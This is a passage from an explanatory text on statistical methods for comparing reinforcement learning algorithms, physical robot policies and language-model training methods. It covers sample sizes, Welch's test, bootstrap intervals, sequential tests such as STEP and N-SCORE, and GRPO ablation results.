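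Small experiments also exaggerate the differences they detect. With five runs per method, an observed gap must be about 1.46 standard deviations to count as significant. If the true gap is 0.5 standard deviations, any significant result in the right direction overstates it almost threefold. Later attempts to reproduce such a result will usually find a smaller gain, even if nobody made a mistake.

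Researchers can estimate $\sigma$ with a pilot study. Colas and colleagues ran two variants of DDPG five times each and got averages of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The difference was not significant, and they calculated that they needed about ten runs of each variant. With ten runs each, the averages were 3,690 and 5,323, and the difference was significant (p = 0.0037). Their calculation was for a one-sided test, which assumes that researchers know in advance which variant can be better. A two-sided test would have required about 13 runs of each.

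A pilot of five runs can give a badly wrong estimate of $\sigma$. In their simulations, the estimate was often 40 percent too low, which would make a study that needs 17 runs appear to need seven. They recommend 20 runs in the pilot, and more runs in the main study than the calculation gives. It is also safer to base $d$ on the smallest gain that would matter to a user than on the gap in the pilot, which may be due to luck. For a claim about methods, the standard deviation should include the variation between hyperparameter searches.

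### Choosing a test

Welch's t-test, the one used for the table, divides the difference in averages by its estimated standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar x_1 - \bar x_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}}$$

Here $\bar x$, $s$ and $n$ are each method's average, standard deviation and number of runs. Unlike the ordinary t-test, Welch's t-test does not assume that both methods vary equally. In three runs each, one of the two invented lift controllers from the start served 89, 91 and 93 percent of passengers within a minute, and the other served 80, 84 and 88 percent. The difference in averages is 7 points with a standard error of 2.6, so $t$ is 2.7. With so few runs, $t$ would have to exceed about 3.2 for the difference to be significant at the 5 percent level. The p-value is about 0.07, and the 95 percent interval for the difference is −1 to 15 points.

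In their 2019 guide, Colas and colleagues compared six statistical tests on simulated scores with normal, skewed and two-peaked distributions. They also trained soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3 192 times each on HalfCheetah and drew samples from the results. Welch's test was the most reliable overall, but its false-positive rate rose to about 10 percent when one distribution was skewed. They therefore suggest a stricter significance level, such as 1 percent, when the shape of the distributions is in doubt.

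Rank-based tests such as the Mann–Whitney test, which statistics courses often recommend for data that are not normal, gave many false positives in these simulations when one method's scores were skewed and the other's were symmetric. Adding runs made this worse. The Mann–Whitney test tests whether a run of one method tends to beat a run of the other, which can be true even when the two methods have the same median. It therefore remains reasonable for a claim about the probability of improvement.

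A permutation test shuffles the method labels among the runs many times and counts how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. Colas and colleagues advise against it for fewer than ten runs because of false positives, but their implementation may be the cause. Four runs can be divided into two pairs in only three ways, so a correct test of two runs against two can never give a p-value below one third. Theirs nevertheless declared a difference in 30 percent of trials when $d$ was 0.5. Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023) note in *AdaStop* that permutation tests keep the chosen false-positive rate at any sample size when they test whether the two distributions are identical.

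### The bootstrap, for one task and for several

The bootstrap resamples the existing runs to estimate how much a result would vary. For the lift controllers, a computer picks three of the new controller's runs at random, with repeats allowed, so it might get 91, 89 and 91. It does the same for the old controller and records the difference between the two averages. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the differences form the confidence interval.

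Here that interval goes from 3 to 11 points. It excludes zero, so the new controller would count as better under a test based on it, but not under Welch's test. The bootstrap interval is too narrow because three runs don't represent the full range of possible runs well. For the new controller alone, the interval is 89 to 93 percent, exactly the range of its three scores. If the distribution is symmetric, the true average lies outside the range of three runs a quarter of the time, so the "95 percent" interval contains it only 75 percent of the time. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 50 runs for a bootstrap test on a single task.

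With several tasks, researchers can use a stratified bootstrap, which resamples each task separately:

1. For each task, draw as many runs as were trained on it, with repeats allowed.
2. Calculate the aggregate score, such as the IQM, from all the drawn runs.
3. Repeat both steps several thousand times.
4. Report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the aggregate scores.

To compare two methods, researchers draw runs for both and record the difference in step 2. Checking by eye whether two separate intervals overlap is less sensitive. If both methods have the same standard error and their 95 percent intervals just touch, the difference is already significant at p = 0.006.

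Agarwal and colleagues checked the stratified version on the Atari benchmark with 100,000 interactions. They trained DER 200 times on each of 26 games, drew 10,000 smaller sets of runs, and counted how many of the resulting intervals contained the score from all 200 runs. Ten runs per game were enough for reliable intervals, because the aggregate then pools 260 scores. With three runs per game, the intervals were too narrow. The procedure never resamples the games, so the intervals describe only these 26 games.

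### A hundred runs of each Atari algorithm

In the same paper, Agarwal and colleagues checked published claims on this benchmark by training five algorithms 100 times on every game. They then drew small sets of these runs to simulate the results researchers would have reported from three, five or ten runs.

The median scores in the original publications, based on 5 to 20 runs, were often far too high or too low. The new runs suggest that DER may be better than OTR, Kielak's retuned Rainbow, although OTR had the higher published median. Agarwal and colleagues put the number of runs needed for the median at 50 to 100, more than the 20 or 30 that folk wisdom considered enough.

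They also compared the algorithm SPR with a copy whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. Confirming a 25 percent improvement in the median took 25 runs per game, and a 10 percent improvement took 100. When they left the copy's scores unchanged, differences of up to 20 percent were still possible with 100 runs. The IQM needed far fewer runs.

A median from few runs is also biased. SPR's expected median differed by 0.03 between 5 and 100 runs, more than a third of its average lead of 0.08 over a competitor. Averaging the medians of many small studies would not remove this bias.

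On six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, most of the algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had been reported to improve on. On the full Atari benchmark, M-IQN had been reported to have a better median than Rainbow, but the intervals for the two medians overlapped heavily. The newer algorithms may still be better, but the published runs could not establish that.

Agarwal and colleagues prefer intervals to significance tests because "significant" and "not significant" are easy to misread. A small study may miss a large difference, while a very large study can detect one too small to matter. It is better to report an interval for the difference, which shows both the size of the gain and whether zero is plausible.

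### Correcting for many comparisons

A paper that compares a new method with five baselines on ten tasks makes 50 comparisons. If no real differences exist and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5 percent level is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or 92 percent. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each of the 50 tests uses a level of 0.1 percent. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5 percent, but for $d = 1$ it raises the number of runs needed per method from 16 to 35.

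A step-down procedure loses less statistical power. Mathieu and colleagues first test the largest difference against a threshold that corrects for all the comparisons. If the difference exceeds it, they remove that comparison and test the next largest against a threshold that corrects only for those remaining. They stop at the first difference that doesn't exceed its threshold. Researchers can also make fewer comparisons. Ranking eight methods takes 28 pairwise tests, but comparing one new method with seven baselines takes only seven. Using a single aggregate score per method also avoids repeating each comparison on every task. Researchers have to choose the comparisons before seeing the results, because reporting only the best of 50 comparisons still requires correcting for all 50.

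### The cost of a rigorous benchmark

In a 2024 position paper, Jordan and colleagues tested whether a benchmark with all these precautions is practical to run. They used eight standard algorithms and 14 small environments, such as balancing a pole and navigating a grid. They ran each of the 112 algorithm-environment pairs about 334,000 times, for a total of about 37 million runs, and treated the results as the true distributions. They then drew 1,000 simulated studies from these distributions at each of six sizes, from 10 to 1,000 seeds per pair, and computed bootstrap intervals corrected for 112 comparisons.

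Jordan and colleagues first asked how many seeds were needed for all the intervals to contain the true values in at least 95 percent of studies. For the usual equal weighting of environments, the paper's text gives more than 100 seeds per pair, but the caption of the relevant plot gives 50, and 100 for a scheme in which an opponent chooses the environment weights. When the opponent also chose the reference algorithms, ten seeds were enough, but only because the intervals were too wide to separate the algorithms. Jordan and colleagues generally advise against relying on bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 seeds.

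That is ten times the number that worked for Agarwal and colleagues, and the difference in design probably explains much of the gap. Agarwal and colleagues checked one algorithm's interval at a time and used medians and IQMs, which ignore extreme runs. Jordan and colleagues used the mean and required all eight intervals to contain their true values at once. After their correction, each interval needed a confidence level of about 99.96 percent. An interval at that level depends on extreme outcomes, which a small sample rarely contains.

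Even trustworthy intervals may be too wide to identify the best algorithm. Doing so could take hundreds or thousands of seeds per pair, unless one algorithm dominated everywhere. Using more environments reduced the uncertainty. Comparing fewer algorithms also reduced it, except when the remaining ones performed similarly.

Even 100 seeds for all 112 pairs means 11,200 training runs. One computer can finish them in eight days if each run takes a minute, but would need almost 31 years if each takes a day. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five runs on each of about 50 Atari games take more than 1,000 GPU-days under the standard protocol.

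### Experiments on how an algorithm works

Jordan and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should not be the only evidence for an algorithmic idea. They want researchers to also run controlled experiments that examine how an algorithm works, which they call scientific testing. Of the 144 non-theoretical reinforcement learning papers they surveyed from NeurIPS 2022, 131 (91 percent) contained benchmark comparisons and 51 (35 percent) contained such experiments.

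They demonstrate the approach with two ways of encouraging exploration. One adds a bonus to the reward for actions that the agent has rarely tried:

$$\tilde r = r + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{\eta(s,a)}}$$

where $\eta(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. The other starts episodes in states that the agent has rarely visited. The test environment was a grid of four rooms with a nearby goal worth 5 points and a distant one worth 10.

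Agents tended to settle for the nearby goal when $\beta$ was small, but with $\beta = 5$ they practically ignored the goals until the bonus had faded. Starting in rarely visited states made agents spend more time in the far room at both values of $\beta$ tested, and it improved their behaviour over more of the grid. None of the methods came close to the best possible behaviour in every state. A benchmark with one value of $\beta$ would have produced a winner without showing that the result depended on $\beta$.

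Such experiments also need repetition, and Jordan and colleagues ran each condition 100 times. The experiments save compute by addressing questions that can be studied in a small environment. When even one full run takes too much compute to repeat, Jordan and colleagues suggest pausing it, switching the exploration method for a short time, measuring the effect, and restoring the saved state before trying another method. This gives several measurements from one run, but they apply only to that run.

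Findings about a mechanism in a small grid may not carry over to a large neural network, and they do not establish which of two methods an engineer should install. Jordan and colleagues accept that benchmarks are still useful for checking whether an idea works at scale, as long as the claims are modest.

### When fewer runs are enough

The case against benchmarking is weaker when the difference between methods is large. If a method improves on its rival by three standard deviations, four or five runs of each will usually show it, and Jordan and colleagues agree that a dominant algorithm is easy to identify. However, researchers rarely know beforehand whether a few runs will be enough. In one comparison by Mathieu and colleagues, five runs each separated SAC from PPO on HalfCheetah, but 30 runs each did not separate them on Hopper.

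Fast simulators shorten each run, though they don't help with physical robots or large language models. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, ran 20 seeds on eight environments for 500 million steps each. With three seeds, the confidence bands overlapped for most of training, so the order of the methods was unclear. By the paper's relative measure, the average interval narrowed from about 90 percent with two seeds to 40 with three and 22 with five. *CRAX* concludes that adding seeds beyond the fifth helps little on most tasks. That is reasonable if the methods are far apart, but 22 percent is a wide interval for judging a 5 percent gain. The paper's main results use ten seeds, with intervals of about 5 percent on the easiest tasks and 30 percent on the hardest.

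A sequential design saves runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is clear. Adding runs until an ordinary test becomes significant is not valid, because each test adds another chance of a false positive. Testing five times at the 5 percent level raises the overall false-positive rate to about 14 percent. AdaStop avoids this by dividing the permitted false-positive rate among the tests. It trains each algorithm a few times, applies a permutation test to all the scores so far, and either reports a difference or trains another batch, up to a fixed maximum.

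Mathieu and colleagues tried AdaStop on the SAC and TD3 scores from Colas and colleagues. With batches of four and a maximum of 20 runs per algorithm, it detected the difference 82 percent of the time and used 12 runs per algorithm on average. Tests with a fixed number of runs needed 15 per algorithm to detect it 80 percent of the time. AdaStop handles one task at a time, and it strictly tests whether two distributions are identical, so it can declare a difference even when their averages are equal. It did so in up to 20 percent of cases in a simulation where the distributions had equal averages but very different shapes. Robot researchers use related designs to reduce the number of physical trials.

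Saving a fifth helps, but a requirement of several hundred runs is still impractical. Jordan and colleagues' argument therefore holds for its main target, the ranking of several similar algorithms over a whole suite. Researchers can still properly test a claim that one method is much better than another on a few named tasks.

### Current practice and how to read error bars

Mathieu and colleagues counted the runs in 18 ICML 2022 papers that used simulated robots of this kind. Eleven used three to five runs, and only three used more than ten. The number still varies in 2026. *CRAX* reports ten seeds and *Why2Speak* reports three. *What Broke & Why* observes that almost nobody runs the hundred seeds needed to confirm a two-point gain.

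Readers need to know what an error bar represents to interpret its length. For five runs, a 95 percent confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors to each side of the average, so a band of one standard error is about a third as wide. The standard deviation describes the spread of individual runs and does not shrink as researchers add more. Readers cannot tell which of these a band shows if the caption is only "shaded area shows variation". With fewer than about ten runs, plotting every run is more informative than any band, and it makes two separate groups of outcomes easy to see.

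A paper should also specify whether each seed is a separate training run, since "five seeds" may refer to five evaluations of one checkpoint. When a table gives the average, the standard deviation and the number of training runs, readers can run Welch's t-test themselves. As a rough guide, with five runs per method and similar spreads, the gap between the averages should be at least one and a half standard deviations to count as evidence of a difference.

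## Comparing robot policies with few physical trials

On a physical robot, rollouts are scarce, as training runs are, because someone has to put the objects back after every attempt. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) report in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that 10 to 60 trials are usually feasible. These trials nearly always compare finished policies rather than training methods, because researchers rarely repeat the training.

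Conditions also change between trials as daylight fades, grippers wear and cameras shift. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* tested ACT from 23 to 25 September 2026 and its first Diffusion Policy models from 28 September to 1 October, so any change in the room between those dates could have affected the comparison. An operator who knows which policy is running can bias the results, for instance by placing an object within easy reach or waiting a little longer before recording a failure.

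### What ten trials can establish

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 papers on learned control of robot hands. Of the 89 that report tests on a real robot, 19 never give the number of trials. Among papers that give a number for each task or condition, the most common number is ten.

The Wilson interval shows how much uncertainty ten trials leave. It contains every true success rate that lies within $z$ standard errors of the observed rate $\hat p$, where $z$ is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence and the standard error is the one that the true rate would produce. For $n$ trials, its limits are

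$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With eight successes in ten trials, the centre of the interval is 0.717 and its half-width is 0.227, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49 to 94 percent. The more familiar formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, breaks down at this size:

| Successes | Wilson interval | Familiar formula |
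|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 49–94% | 55–105% |
| 10 of 10 | 72–100% | 100–100% |
| 40 of 50 | 67–89% | 69–91% |
| 160 of 200 | 74–85% | 74–86% |

Comparing two policies takes more trials than measuring one. Abuelsamen points out that even a gap of 20 percentage points is not statistically distinguishable with 20 trials per policy. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, calculates that distinguishing a 60 percent success rate from a 70 percent one takes about 356 independent trials of each policy. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, two tests of the same checkpoint differed by an average of two successes in ten trials. Two identical policies that succeed half the time would differ by about 1.8 on average by chance.

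### The Toyota protocol

*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) urges researchers to report their experimental conditions, use several metrics, analyse the results statistically and describe how policies fail. The LBM team at the Toyota Research Institute applied this advice on a large scale in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). A large behaviour model (LBM) is a policy trained on many tasks at once, here on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations. The team tested whether such a policy, after further training on one task, beats a policy trained on that task alone.

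Each hardware comparison went as follows:

1. The operator sees an image of the desired starting scene laid over the live camera picture, and moves the objects until the two match.
2. Every policy runs once from this starting scene, in random order. The operator does not know which policy is running, and restores the scene after each run.
3. The operator answers yes-or-no questions about each run, such as whether the robot grasped the apple or dropped it.
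4. The operator moves on to the next starting scene, until each policy has had 50 rollouts on the task.

In simulation, each policy had 200 rollouts per task, from starting conditions that were identical for all policies.

Running every policy from one scene before setting up the next spreads the effects of slow changes, such as fading light, evenly across the policies. It can also save trials. Abuelsamen calculates that detecting a 20-point difference in success rate takes 57 matched pairs, compared with about 100 unmatched trials of each policy. The saving depends on how often one policy succeeds where the other fails. The calculation assumes this happens in 30 percent of pairs, but robotics papers don't report this figure.

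The team also had other people check the operators' answers for about 27 percent of nearly 2,700 recorded rollouts. These reviewers disagreed with the operator about success in 2.3 percent of the rollouts they checked, and with 6.25 percent of the answers overall. Errors of this size matter little for a 20-point gap but could obscure a gap of two or three points.

The LBMs with further training beat the single-task policies in results aggregated over tasks, in simulation and on hardware. They matched the single-task policies with a third to a fifth of the task-specific data. Their advantage grew when the team changed the lighting, textures and camera positions. Of 16 simulated tasks from the training set, they were significantly better on three under normal conditions and on ten under changed ones. LBMs without further training showed no consistent advantage.

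After the trials, the team found a bug that had incorrectly rescaled some of the LBMs' training data. Repeating the hardware trials was too expensive, so the team ran a smaller check in simulation. The corrected model did about as well as the original under normal conditions and better under changed ones. The bug affected only the LBMs, so the study probably understates their advantage.

The Toyota team warns that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise due to insufficient statistical power". Its own trials could also miss moderate differences. When success rates are near 50 percent, which the team aimed for, 50 unmatched rollouts per policy reliably detect only gaps of about 28 percentage points or more, and 200 detect gaps of about 14 or more. The team also says its intervals exclude variation between training runs.

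### RoboArena and RoboColosseum

A single laboratory can match starting conditions closely, but it covers few rooms and objects. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spreads its trials over seven academic institutions that all own the same model of robot arm. A central server picks two policies at random and gives the evaluator only their network addresses. The evaluator chooses a scene and a task, then runs both policies one after the other from closely matched starts. The evaluator scores each policy from 0 to 100 for progress and states which was better and why. Starting conditions only have to match within a pair, so no laboratory has to copy another's set-up.

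The simplest way to turn such preferences into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy an ability $\theta$ and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

If policy A's ability is 1 higher than policy B's, A should win 73 percent of the time. Fitting the abilities to all the recorded preferences gives the ranking. Atreya and colleagues extended the model to account for differences in task difficulty.

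They compared seven policies in 612 pairs. To check the resulting ranking, they also had evaluators run the other five policies on each pair's task, for a total of 4,284 rollouts, and ranked all seven by average progress. The ranking from the pairs agreed with this exhaustive ranking better than one from a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks and 44 episodes per policy. Some of that better agreement may reflect shared tasks and scenes, since the pairs used the same ones as the exhaustive ranking and the conventional evaluation used different ones.

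Abuelsamen criticises *RoboArena* for reporting neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials for each policy. Without them, readers cannot tell which neighbouring policies in the ranking are reliably ordered. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026) write in *AnyRank* that Bradley–Terry rankings tend to look definitive but can often be wrong when there are few trials.

*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both intervals and counts for a larger project of this kind, with 5,699 blinded comparisons at 124 sites on four types of robot. In a separate set of tests, the team fine-tuned five policies on the same 100 demonstrations per task and ran each policy 25 times per task. GR00T N1.7 came first on the low-cost SO-101 arm, with an average success rate of 82 percent against 78 for π0.5. On a Franka research arm, π0.5 succeeded in 84 percent of trials and GR00T N1.7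 in 42. Across the robots, the rankings had a Kendall's W of 0.24, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. Each robot had its own five tasks, so the disagreement may come from the tasks as much as from the robots.

### Why checking the results early is a problem

Physical trials produce results one at a time, which makes it tempting to test for significance repeatedly as they come in. As with training runs, this raises the false-positive rate. One extra test after 20 of 40 trials raises it from 5 to about 8 percent, and 50 equally spaced tests raise it to about 32 percent.

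Testing after every trial raises the false positive rate because the lead between two equal policies fluctuates by chance. A single test planned for trial 40 uses only the lead at that point. A team that tests after every trial and stops at the first significant result stops at a temporary peak that further trials would probably have erased.

Sequential tests account in advance for repeated checks of the results. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues designed one called STEP for trials that either succeed or fail. Evaluators choose a maximum number of trials and a permitted false-positive rate, say 5 percent. STEP then computes whether to stop or continue for every possible pair of success counts at every stage. It spreads the 5 percent over all the stages, keeping the total chance of a false positive within that limit however close the two policies are. If the trials run out before the test reaches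 a decision, the comparison is inconclusive. In Snyder and colleagues' experiments, STEP needed up to 32 percent fewer trials than earlier sequential tests.

### N-SCORE line by line

STEP cannot use scores between 0 and 1. N-SCORE, a test from Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, accepts any score with a known minimum and maximum. It keeps a running number that measures the evidence that a new policy is better than an old one:

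1. Choose the permitted false-positive rate $\alpha$ and the maximum number of trials. Set the evidence $X$ to 1.
2. Run each policy once and record its score, from 0 for no progress to 1 for complete success.
3. Multiply the evidence by $1 + k(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})$, where $r_{\text{new}}$ and $r_{\text{old}}$ are the two scores and $k$ is a number between 0 and 1.
4. If $X$ has reached $1/\alpha$, stop and conclude that the new policy is better on average.
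5. If the maximum number of trials has been reached, stop without a conclusion.
6. Otherwise, choose $k$ for the next pair, using only the scores recorded so far, and return to step 2.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.05, so the evidence has to reach 20, and $k$ stays at 0.5. Each time the new policy succeeds and the old one fails, the evidence grows by a factor of 1.5. After seven such wins in a row it is 17.1, and after eight it is 25.6, so the test stops. If both policies succeed or both fail, the evidence doesn't change. If only the old policy succeeds, the evidence halves. One such loss at the start raises the number of wins needed from eight to ten.

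The threshold works because the evidence changes like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 dollar and can never go into debt. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the average factor is at most 1, so the gambler's bets are fair at best, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. This holds for any stopping time, so the team may look at the evidence after every pair. The limit applies to how often the test favors the new policy when it is no better. The formula in the paper's theorem is written as the probability that a particular positive result is wrong, which is a different quantity.

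Choosing $k$ is like choosing how much to bet. With $k = 1$, five straight wins are enough, because $2^5 = 32$, but a single loss permanently reduces the evidence to zero. N-SCORE therefore uses the earlier scores to estimate which $k$ would make the evidence grow fastest. It must choose $k$ before seeing the next pair, because a gambler who bets after seeing the result can always win. The published version starts with $k = 0$, so it uses the first pair only to choose later values of $k$.

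### What early stopping and partial credit save

Partial credit lets the test distinguish two policies even when neither finishes the task. Suppose the new policy always completes 80 percent of the steps and the old one always completes 40 percent. Both have a success rate of zero, so a test that counts only successes never stops. With partial credit and $k = 0.5$, each pair multiplies the evidence by 1.2, and the test stops after 17 pairs.

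On hard tasks, often no policy succeeds, but some make more progress than others. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on a humanoid robot, no policy completed any of the five tasks, but average progress ranged from 13 to 23 percent.

Snyder and colleagues measured the reduction in trials by replaying recorded trials from the Toyota study that compared a policy with multitask training to a single-task policy. The table gives the number of trials per policy that each test needed to reach a decision.

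| Task | STEP, success only | N-SCORE, partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| *Hardware, at most 50 trials* | | |
| Install a bicycle rotor | no decision | no decision |
| Cut an apple | no decision | 29 |
| Clean up litter | no decision | 36 |
| Clear a counter | 23 | 16 |
| Set up breakfast | 15 | 12 |
| *Simulation, at most 200 trials* | | |
| Dump vegetables | 154 | 38 |
| Put away a container | 169 | 33 |
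| Put away fruit | 40 | 10 |
| Separate fruit | 77 | 18 |
| Turn an object upside down | no decision | no decision |

The full hardware set has 500 trials, counting both policies. STEP used 376 of them (25 percent fewer), and N-SCORE with partial credit used 286 (43 percent fewer). In simulation, STEP used 1,280 of 2,000 trials (36 percent fewer), and N-SCORE used 598 (70 percent fewer).

On hardware, an older sequential test called WSR needed 260 trials, slightly fewer than N-SCORE, so the extra saving there comes from partial credit and not from how N-SCORE chooses $k$. N-SCORE did better on four of the *RoboArena* policies, separating all four after 1,419 trials, while WSR used 1,881 and still could not separate two of them. This reanalysis provides some of the statistical support that *RoboArena* lacked.

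The percentages depend on the number of trials planned, and Snyder and colleagues call the figure of 50 trials per task arbitrary. A team that had planned 30 per task would have saved less by stopping early.

A test on partial credit also doesn't show which policy succeeds more often, because the policy that gets further on average may finish the task less often. When Nguyen and colleagues had a Franka arm put a towel in a basket, LingBot-VLA v2 averaged 80 percent progress and GR00T N1.7 averaged 76 percent, but LingBot-VLA v2 completed the task in only 36 percent of trials, compared with 56 percent for GR00T N1.7. Researchers should therefore report success rates alongside partial credit, and decide which steps earn credit and how much each is worth before the trials.

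Ranking several policies raises the problem of multiple comparisons again, since seven policies form 21 pairs. Badithela and colleagues combine N-SCORE with a scheme that divides the permitted error among the pairs. Once one pair is decided, its share goes to the remaining pairs, which makes them easier to decide. New trials go to the policies in the undecided pairs. Their method needed up to 50 percent fewer hardware trials than other rigorous methods.

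### Dependent trials, few objects and unreliable simulators

All these tests assume that trials are independent, but *Physical AI* notes that a shared set-up or operator, or continuous operation, can make their outcomes correlated. Suppose a team runs 50 trials in five sessions of ten, and outcomes within a session have a correlation of 0.1. The variance of the average is $1 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.9$ times what it would be with independent trials, so the 50 trials give about as much information as 26 independent ones. Alternating the policies within each session removes session effects that the policies share from the comparison. It doesn't remove effects that differ between them, such as morning light that helps only one policy, and a sequential test might stop before the light changes.

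Comparing policies from few trials is harder for factory robots, because they work without resets and each job starts from the state the last one left. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark for such work, calculates that a policy with a 95 percent success rate would complete 20 jobs in a row only 36 percent of the time if the jobs were independent. In practice, one dropped part may block the next ten jobs. It is therefore safer to compute confidence intervals by treating each run, rather than each job, as one independent sample.

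Repeated trials with the same few objects also provide little information about how a policy will perform on other objects. If a policy's success rate varies between objects with a standard deviation of 30 points, an average over five objects has a standard error of at least 13 points, however many times the robot tries each one. Abuelsamen found 40 papers that state how many unfamiliar objects they tested, and half of those papers used ten or fewer.

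Simulation can supply more objects and trials, but its results may not match the robot's. Abuelsamen cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 attempts at a task in simulation and 47 of 50 on the real arm. Small differences in the rules can cause a mismatch. The Toyota team's policies turned a mug upright more often on hardware than in simulation. A time limit ended each simulated attempt, while the operator decided when to stop on hardware. When the team applied the simulator's time limit to the hardware recordings, the success rate fell to a level similar to the simulator's.

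A simulator can still help plan hardware trials. Badithela and colleagues use simulated results to guess which pairs of policies will be easiest to separate, and give those pairs a larger initial share of the permitted error. They must set these shares before the first hardware trial. A wrong guess then requires extra trials but does not raise the limit on the chance of a false ranking.

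## Comparing language-model policies and agents

A language model is also a policy. Its observation is the text so far, and its action is the choice of the next token, which is a word or part of a word, based on the probability it assigns to every possible token. When a model answers a maths question, an episode is one complete answer, and the reward might be 1 for a correct final number and 0 otherwise. When a model operates a computer, researchers usually count in larger steps, so an observation is a screenshot and an action is a click, a swipe or some typed text.

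Some studies compare training methods by applying each one to the same starting model. Others compare complete agents, each consisting of a model, its prompts, its tools, the program that connects them and a limit on the number of steps. Changing any of these produces a different policy.

### Which parts of GRPO matter

PPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) are two common algorithms for training language models to reason. In both, the model writes answers, and the algorithm raises the probability of tokens that led to more reward than expected and lowers the probability of the others. The difference between the actual and the expected reward is the advantage. PPO trains a second network to predict the expected reward. With GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and the algorithm compares the answers with one another. For an answer with reward $R_i$ in a group of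 $G$, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Both algorithms then try to increase the following quantity for every token:

$$\min\left[\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\right]$$

Here $\rho$ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated the answer. Clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio far from 1 in a single round. GRPO also penalizes drift from a reference model.

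In *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026) removed parts of GRPO to find out which are necessary. They trained three small models on 1,800 school maths problems, with eight answers per problem, and tested them on nine benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy on the five English maths benchmarks, calculated from the individual scores.

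| Method | Difference from GRPO | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | No further training | 19.8 | 32.8 | 17.2 |
| GRPO | – | 25.6 | 37.3 | 20.1 |
| RGRA | No ratio or clipping | 26.5 | 38.3 | 20.2 |
| Positive-only GRPO | Ignores below-average answers | 17.0 | 35.7 | 19.8 |
| REINFORCE | RGRA with raw rewards as advantages | 22.6 | 30.9 | 19.0 |
| RAFT | Imitates the best answer in each group | 8.7 | 36.0 | 19.0 |

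Carrino and colleagues conclude that training needs negative feedback and advantages but not clipping. The evidence for negative feedback comes mostly from the smallest model. Without this feedback, its answers collapsed to a minimal length within 20 training steps. On the two larger models, positive-only GRPO scored at most 1.6 points below GRPO. All these methods used the same learning rate, and a lower one might have prevented the collapse.

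RGRA, the version without clipping, beat GRPO in 17 of 27 comparisons, lost nine and tied one. On Llama, each method won four. Leaving out the tie, a fair coin would give at least 17 heads in 26 tosses about 8 percent of the time, and these comparisons are less independent than coin tosses because nine comparisons come from each trained model. The paper reports one score per comparison and no error bars, so the results show that RGRA is competitive with GRPO but don't establish that it is better.

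There is also a mathematical reason to expect a small difference. If the algorithm makes only one update from each batch of answers, the ratio $\rho$ equals 1 when it computes the update, so clipping has no effect and GRPO and RGRA make the same update. They differ only when the algorithm reuses a batch for several updates, and the paper's hyperparameter list does not give the number of updates per batch for either method.

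### Three algorithms on one model

Lian's *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) compared the three algorithms on one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that drops the drift penalty, lets token probabilities rise further than they can fall, and weights all tokens equally so that long answers count fully. It also includes dynamic sampling, which draws more samples when the answers to a question are all correct or all wrong, because such groups have no advantages to learn from. Lian trained the model on Countdown, a game in which players use arithmetic to reach a target number, and tested it on four other benchmarks.

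| Benchmark | Starting model | PPO | GRPO | DAPO without dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48.4 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 53.3 |
| MATH | 23.3 | 25.1 | 24.7 | 25.4 |
| BBH | 35.3 | 36.8 | 36.9 | 36.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.8 | 27.1 | 28.2 | 30.0 |

Dynamic sampling increased the computing time of each step by more than 25 percent without improving accuracy, so the DAPO column shows the better of two versions. The algorithms' scores differ by at most three points on any benchmark. If scores vary by about five points between seeds alone, as *What Broke & Why* estimates, one result per cell is not enough to rank the algorithms.

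The two studies also report different GSM8K scores for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B before either trained it. Carrino and colleagues measured 61.1 percent, and Lian measured 48.4 percent. This 12.7-point gap is larger than any gain from training that either study reports on that benchmark, and it can only come from how they ran the test. In Lian's tests, raising the limit on answer length from 2,500 to 16,000 tokens alone increased another small model's score on the Math500 benchmark from 52.2 to 73.4. A trained model's score is therefore only comparable with a base score measured under the same conditions.

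### Reported reasoning gains, measured again

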